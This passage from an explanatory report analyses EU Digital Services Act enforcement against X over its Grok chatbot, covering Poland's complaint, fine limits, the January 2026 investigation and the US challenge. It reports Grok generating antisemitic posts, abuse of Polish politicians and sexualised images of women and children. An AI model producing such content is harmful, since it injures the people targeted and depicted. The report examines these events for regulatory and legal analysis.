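Poland had only a temporary coordinator in July 2025. The Commission had referred the country to the EU's Court of Justice on 7 May for failing to implement the DSA properly, according to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments on the DSA*. Six days later, the cabinet made the president of UKE temporary coordinator with limited tasks, according to UKE's *Digital Services Coordinator*. Standerski could therefore call Przemysław Kuna the coordinator long before the implementing law took effect. But the complaint that Standerski described to the Sejm was a letter from the ministry. Gawkowski could not have ordered UKE to send a formal request, because coordinators must not take instructions from any other public authority.

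Article 70 lets the Commission order temporary measures in urgent cases before it reaches a final decision. The Commission needs proceedings that could lead to a finding of non-compliance, initial evidence of a breach, and a risk of serious damage to users. xAI had already switched off Grok's public replies by the time Gawkowski wrote, which removed most of the urgency. The Commission could have had a stronger case for temporary measures if the abuse had resumed when Grok came back.

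### Why Poland could not use the DSA to block X

Gawkowski's talk of switching off X had little support in the DSA. Article 51 does allow a court to restrict access to a service temporarily, but only at the end of a long process:

- The regulator must have exhausted its other powers, while the breach continues and causes serious harm.
- It must first require the company's management to produce an action plan and carry it out.
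- If that fails, the breach must also involve a crime that threatens people's lives or safety.
- The regulator can then ask a court in its own country for an order, which lasts four weeks and can be extended.

For X, the regulator would be Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán and the court would also be Irish. The Commission can ask the regulator to begin this process but cannot itself block X. Calls for a second Holocaust might threaten people's lives, unlike insults to a prime minister, but xAI had stopped Grok's replies within a day, so there was no continuing breach for a court to end.

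National authorities have more freedom over individual posts. Under Article 9, an authority that issues an order against specific illegal content must name the law, explain why the content breaks it, and identify where it is. A Polish court or official with the necessary powers under national law could therefore order X to remove one of Grok's replies. But using Polish telecoms law to shut down the whole network because X managed its risks badly would be very hard to reconcile with the Commission's exclusive power over risk-management duties.

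### How large a fine could be

The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently broke the rules up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover in the previous financial year. X argued that only its Dublin subsidiary's turnover should count towards this limit. The Commission decided to count the turnover of the whole economic unit under Musk's control. X did not supply that figure when asked.

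The real figures are confidential, so the turnovers below are invented to show the effect:

| Whose turnover counts | Turnover (invented) | Maximum fine per breach |
|---|---|---|
| The Dublin subsidiary | €400 million | €24 million |
| X Holdings Corp. | €2.5 billion | €150 million |
| All the companies Musk controls | €20 billion | €1.2 billion |

The invented figure for X Holdings is at least possible. In December 2025 the European Commission imposed three fines of €35 million to €45 million each, €120 million in total, and stated that even the total was below 6% of X Holdings' turnover, so that turnover must have been at least €2 billion in 2024. If only the Dublin company's turnover had counted, and it had been €400 million, each of the three fines would have exceeded the 6% limit.

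The limit on fines applies to each breach separately, so failing to assess Grok's risks and failing to reduce them could lead to two fines. Because xAI now belongs to SpaceX, SpaceX's revenue would probably count toward the limit in a future case, even if a court refused to treat Musk personally as part of the provider.

The Commission would be unlikely to impose a fine near the maximum for the July posts alone. It has to consider the nature, gravity, duration and recurrence of a breach, and the faulty instructions were live for about 16 hours. A failure to assess Grok at all would have lasted much longer. If X ignored a final decision, the Commission could add daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover, or about €340,000 a day for a company with annual turnover of €2.5 billion.

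### The AI Act came too late

The EU's AI Act regulates AI developers more directly, but its duties for general-purpose models, the kind that power Grok, began only on 2 August 2025, 25 days after the posts about Tusk. Developers of models on the market before that date have until August 2027 to comply. The AI Act would not necessarily replace the DSA in a similar case today. As Yaşar explains, when a company builds such a model into a very large online platform, the AI Act's preamble presumes that managing the model's risks under the DSA is enough, unless significant risks emerge that the DSA does not cover. How the two laws will work together remains unclear, partly because they define "systemic risk" differently.

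## What the Commission did from July 2025 to December 2026

When Gawkowski wrote, the Commission already had a case open against X. It dated from 18 December 2023 and covered six matters. Three were about transparency: the blue checkmarks on users' profiles, X's archive of adverts, and researchers' access to data. The others were X's handling of reports about illegal posts, its measures against illegal content such as terrorist material, and the risks of its recommender system. Poland's request to extend this case to Grok made sense because Grok's hate speech was obviously connected to the part on illegal content.

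Others shared Gawkowski's view that the case was slow. In January 2025 members of the European Parliament asked for faster and stronger action against X and Meta, and Virkkunen defended the Commission's record, as Kroet reported in *EU tech chief defends Commission's digital enforcement in face of criticism* (2025).

### Ten weeks to a request for information

Thomas Regnier, the Commission's spokesman on digital matters, confirmed on 10 July that Poland's letter had arrived and said a response would follow "in due course". It is unclear whether Virkkunen replied to Gawkowski.

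Regnier was more definite about the law. According to an AFP report in The Times of Israel, the Commission had looked into how X and Grok work together and concluded that the chatbot was "definitely integrated" into the network. In remarks quoted in Kroet's *EU Commission talking to X about Grok’s antisemitic comments*, Regnier said X therefore had to assess the risks from Grok. Within two days of the posts, the Commission had taken a position on the main legal obstacle, which was whether X's duties extend to its chatbot.

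Sandro Gozi, a French member of the European Parliament, urged the Commission that week to open a formal inquiry. He wrote that the case raised "serious concerns" about X's compliance with the DSA and about how the EU governs generative AI (Kolodny, *Musk’s xAI faces European scrutiny over Grok’s ‘horrific’ antisemitic posts*). His liberal group, Renew Europe (2025), published his complaint that the Commission had been "slow and soft in applying the DSA". Gozi argued that either the Commission was failing to apply the law or the law had a gap for AI-generated content that the EU needed to close immediately. Regnier's statement suggests that the Commission did not think it lacked a law.

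The Commission generally answered such criticism by saying it was already moving fast. In reply to a separate question from the parliament, Virkkunen (2025), in *Parliamentary question*, described its enforcement of the DSA as "swift and decisive". As evidence she listed formal proceedings, requests for information, orders to retain data and discussions with companies.

On Monday 14 July the Commission called in representatives of xAI. A spokesperson told Kolodny that a technical meeting would take place the next day. On 19 September, ten weeks after Gawkowski's letter, the Commission took its first formal step on Grok by sending X a request for information. According to a later Commission press release, reprinted by the South African news site IT-Online, the request included questions about the antisemitic content that @grok had generated in mid-2025. In describing the request, the Commission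 did not mention the insults to Tusk or other Polish politicians.

This request for information made the July posts part of a legal inquiry, which Regnier's statements had not done, although such a request is not an accusation.

On 21 November 2025, Regnier called Grok's output "appalling" and contrary to Europe's fundamental rights and values. He said the Commission was in touch with X about hate speech from Grok because the company had to act against the risks, according to Reuters' *EU is in touch with X regarding hate speech content on Grok* (2025). His position had hardly changed since July, when he also held X responsible and said the Commission was talking to it.

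### The December fine

On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, in the first non-compliance decision under the DSA. The date, five months after Poland's complaint, might suggest a connection with Grok, but there was none. Pingen (2026), in *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act*, sets out the three breaches:

- X let people buy a blue checkmark without a meaningful check of who they were, which gave other users a false impression that the account was authentic.
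- Its archive of adverts lacked clear information about what an advert contained and who had paid for it, and had barriers that made it hard to search.
- It failed to give researchers effective access to public data.

The Commission had provisionally found these faults in July 2024, eight months before Grok began replying to users in public. Under the DSA, it can base a final decision only on objections the company has had a chance to answer. To punish X for Grok's posts in the same decision, the Commission would have needed to investigate them, issue new preliminary findings and wait for X's reply.

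The fine also left the rest of the 2023 case unfinished, including the part on illegal content. Two years after opening the case, the Commission had decided the questions about labels, archives and data, where it could compare X's design with fairly specific rules. It had not decided whether X did enough about hate speech, which requires judging what measures are reasonable.

### The image scandal

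X users had asked Grok to alter photographs, and the resulting sexualised images prompted Gawkowski's appeal to Nawrocki at the turn of the year. Euronews (2026) reported millions of these images within weeks. Vergnolle cites a count of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, some showing physical harm.

The Commission reacted much faster than it had in July. On Monday 5 January 2026 it called the images of undressed women and children unlawful and appalling. That Thursday it told X to keep all internal documents and data about Grok until the end of 2026, according to Deccan Chronicle's *EU Commission Has Ordered X To Retain All Grok Documents*. This expanded an order from the previous year about X's algorithms and the spread of illegal content, according to The Decoder's *EU orders X to preserve all Grok-related documents through 2026*. The new order did not open an investigation,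 but it matters for the July posts because X now had to keep any records it still had of how the retired instructions went live.

In a social media post that week, the European Commission said it was still reviewing X's responses to a detailed request about Grok. If this was the September request, the review had lasted well over three months.

Politicians continued to press the Commission to act. The Irish party Labour (2026) published a letter to Virkkunen dated 16 January. Its writer considered the images child sexual abuse material and pointed to investigations in France and Ireland. Members of the European Parliament were also pressing for a case, according to *Musk's Grok to learn next week about EU decision* (Newman, 2026). The Commission opened a case on 26 January.

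### What the January case covers

The Commission opened a new investigation that day into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of building Grok into its network. It also extended the 2023 case to cover all the systemic risks of X's recommender system, including those from X's recently announced switch to a Grok-based system.

The new investigation has two parts. The first concerns the spread of illegal content, gender-based violence, and serious damage to people's physical and mental well-being. The second concerns whether X sent the Commission a special risk assessment before launching Grok functions that could critically affect X's risks.

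The new investigation probably covers the July 2025 posts, though the Commission has not said so explicitly. It used the words "such as" to introduce sexualised images as an example of illegal content, and it listed text generation among the Grok functions that X had deployed. The background to its announcement also mentioned its September questions about the antisemitic posts. Virkkunen then said that the Commission was analysing risks linked to Grok beyond the image feature, which X had already modified, Euronews reported on 27 January.

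The antisemitic posts fit this scope better than the abuse of Tusk. The Commission expressly named illegal content, which can include hate speech. It did not name harm to civic debate or elections, which would most naturally cover replies calling a prime minister a traitor. It could add that harm, since its list is open-ended. It could also find a breach based on the images alone, without discussing any post in Polish.

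Poland may have more to gain if the Commission finds that X should have assessed Grok's public replies before launching them and did not, because that breach would concern the feature that produced the July posts.

The recommender case is less relevant because it concerns how X selects posts for users, whereas the main fault in July was what Grok wrote. X's recommender may have helped the most popular Polish post reach 880,000 views, but the view count does not show how people found it.

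When the Commission opened formal proceedings in the new case, national regulators lost their power to enforce the DSA over the same suspected breaches. The Commission said it had worked closely with Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán, which remains associated with the investigation, to prepare it.

Gawkowski claimed that the Commission had acted at Poland's request. He had asked for an investigation of Grok and the Commission did open one, but it is doubtful that his request was the reason. The Commission had held his letter for more than six months without opening a case, then opened one within about four weeks of the image scandal. In its announcement, it credited the Irish regulator's help and did not mention Poland. The July complaint may still have contributed through the September request, since the Commission already had some of X's answers about Grok when the images appeared.

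### X's repairs and the court challenge

While the Grok case continued, X challenged the December fine in the EU's General Court in February 2026. X also had to propose ways to correct the three breaches, and the Commission accepted its plan in mid-July. X had already changed the label on its blue checkmarks from "verified" to "premium", according to AFP's *EU accepts X's plan to fix digital content violations* (2026).

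Under the plan, X will improve its advert archive's search features and publish more information about each advert. It will process researchers' applications faster, give them public data for free, and stop using its terms of service to forbid eligible researchers from collecting public data themselves. X has six months to make the changes and must then submit an independent audit, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026).

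In June, the European Board for Digital Services, the joint body of the national regulators, said that the proposed changes were partially adequate but that the audit arrangements, and therefore the plan as a whole, were insufficient. The Commission still approved the plan, after clarifying several points that X must take into account. According to *X's plan for remedying EU digital law breaches* (Brandstätter, 2026), the approval lets X avoid penalty payments while it carries out the plan.

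None of this requires X to change Grok. Better access to data might help indirectly, because @grok's replies are public posts. Researchers who could collect them freely could measure how often Grok abuses people in Polish and see what users had asked it, instead of relying on screenshots.

The US government sided with X over the fine. President Donald Trump called the fine censorship, and a few weeks later the State Department announced sanctions on five people, including the former EU commissioner Thierry Breton. On 24 September 2026 the Justice Department said it had applied to support X in the General Court. Brett Shumate, an assistant attorney general, accused the Commission of trying "to reach American companies not present or operating within its jurisdiction", as Cook and Chan reported in *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (2026).

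X has a subsidiary in Dublin and millions of users in the EU, so Shumate's complaint is weak if he meant X's European business. It is stronger if he meant the American parent companies, which the Commission treated as part of the same provider. If the judges rule that only the Dublin company counts as the provider, that would lower the limit on any future fine in the Grok case and make it harder to hold X responsible for decisions made at xAI.

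Regnier replied that the EU had a "sovereign right" to make laws to protect its citizens. He said the Commission was ready to defend its position in court and added, "We have a lot of evidence at our disposal."

### The Grok case in December 2026

On 3 December 2026, more than ten months after the Commission opened the Grok investigation, the case was still open, and the Commission had announced neither preliminary findings nor a final decision. Vergnolle described the outcome that day as a test of the whole DSA. The Commission had said in January that it might impose interim measures if X did not make meaningful changes. Vergnolle mentions no such measures, and X's changes to the image feature may have made them harder to justify. As issued in January, the order to keep documents about Grok runs until the end of December 2026.

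An EU ban on AI tools that undress people in images took effect in the same week as Vergnolle's article. Steve Peers, a law professor at Royal Holloway, notes in a running summary of EU platform law that the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine in August. The Commission now supervises that chatbot directly, whereas its January case against X relies on Grok being part of the social network.

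Other DSA cases give some idea of how long this one might take:

| Case | Formal proceedings | Preliminary findings | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X: checkmarks, adverts and data | December 2023 | July 2024 | €120 million fine in December 2025 |
| Meta: scam adverts | April 2024 | December 2026 | Open |
| X: Grok | January 2026 | None announced | Open |

The Meta case, like the Grok case, concerns poor assessment and reduction of risks. The Commission opened it long before Poland asked for a fine and took more than two and a half years to reach preliminary findings. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) criticises Meta for failing to reduce a risk the company had itself identified and that stayed largely unchanged through four annual reports. X's omission of Grok from its reports looks easier to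 prove, since the Commission need only read them, provided it can show that Grok belonged there.

### Whether the Commission was too slow

Vergnolle argues that if regulators cannot secure real consequences for images of child abuse, which are the most clearly illegal, they will struggle with more contested harms. Insults to a prime minister are one example. She also asks whether the EU needed a new ban when it had not yet enforced its existing law. She considers the failures at xAI basic, and cites internal documents, reported by the Washington Post, according to which Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025, a period that includes July, when Poland complained.

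The Commission can reasonably defend the time it takes after opening a case. It has to gather documents, issue preliminary findings, let the company see the file and reply, and consult the national regulators. X has shown that it will go to court, and the US government now supports it in doing so. A rushed decision that the judges annulled would be worse for Poland than a late one. Companies can also shorten the process by offering commitments. On the day it fined X, the Commission accepted binding commitments from TikTok over a similar advert archive, seven months after its preliminary findings and without a fine.

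This defence does not explain the delay between July 2025 and January 2026. The Commission needs only a suspicion to open formal proceedings, and by 10 July it had concluded that Grok was part of X and that X had to assess its risks. It could have asked at once whether X had done so. Instead it took ten weeks to send formal questions and another four months to open a case, during which Grok produced more hate speech and then the sexualised images. An earlier case might not have prevented the images, but X would have added the image feature to a system already under formal investigation.

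The Commission had some reasons to wait. xAI had apologised, removed the retired instructions and deleted posts, so the immediate danger had passed, and the Commission may have wanted X's answers before committing investigators. American pressure may also explain the delay. Vergnolle describes it as intense, but there is no direct evidence that it delayed the Grok case, which the Commission opened only weeks after the sanctions on Breton. The scale of the harm probably explains more. Grok's abusive posts in July continued for about a day, while the image scandal went on for weeks and had identifiable victims, including many private individuals and some children.
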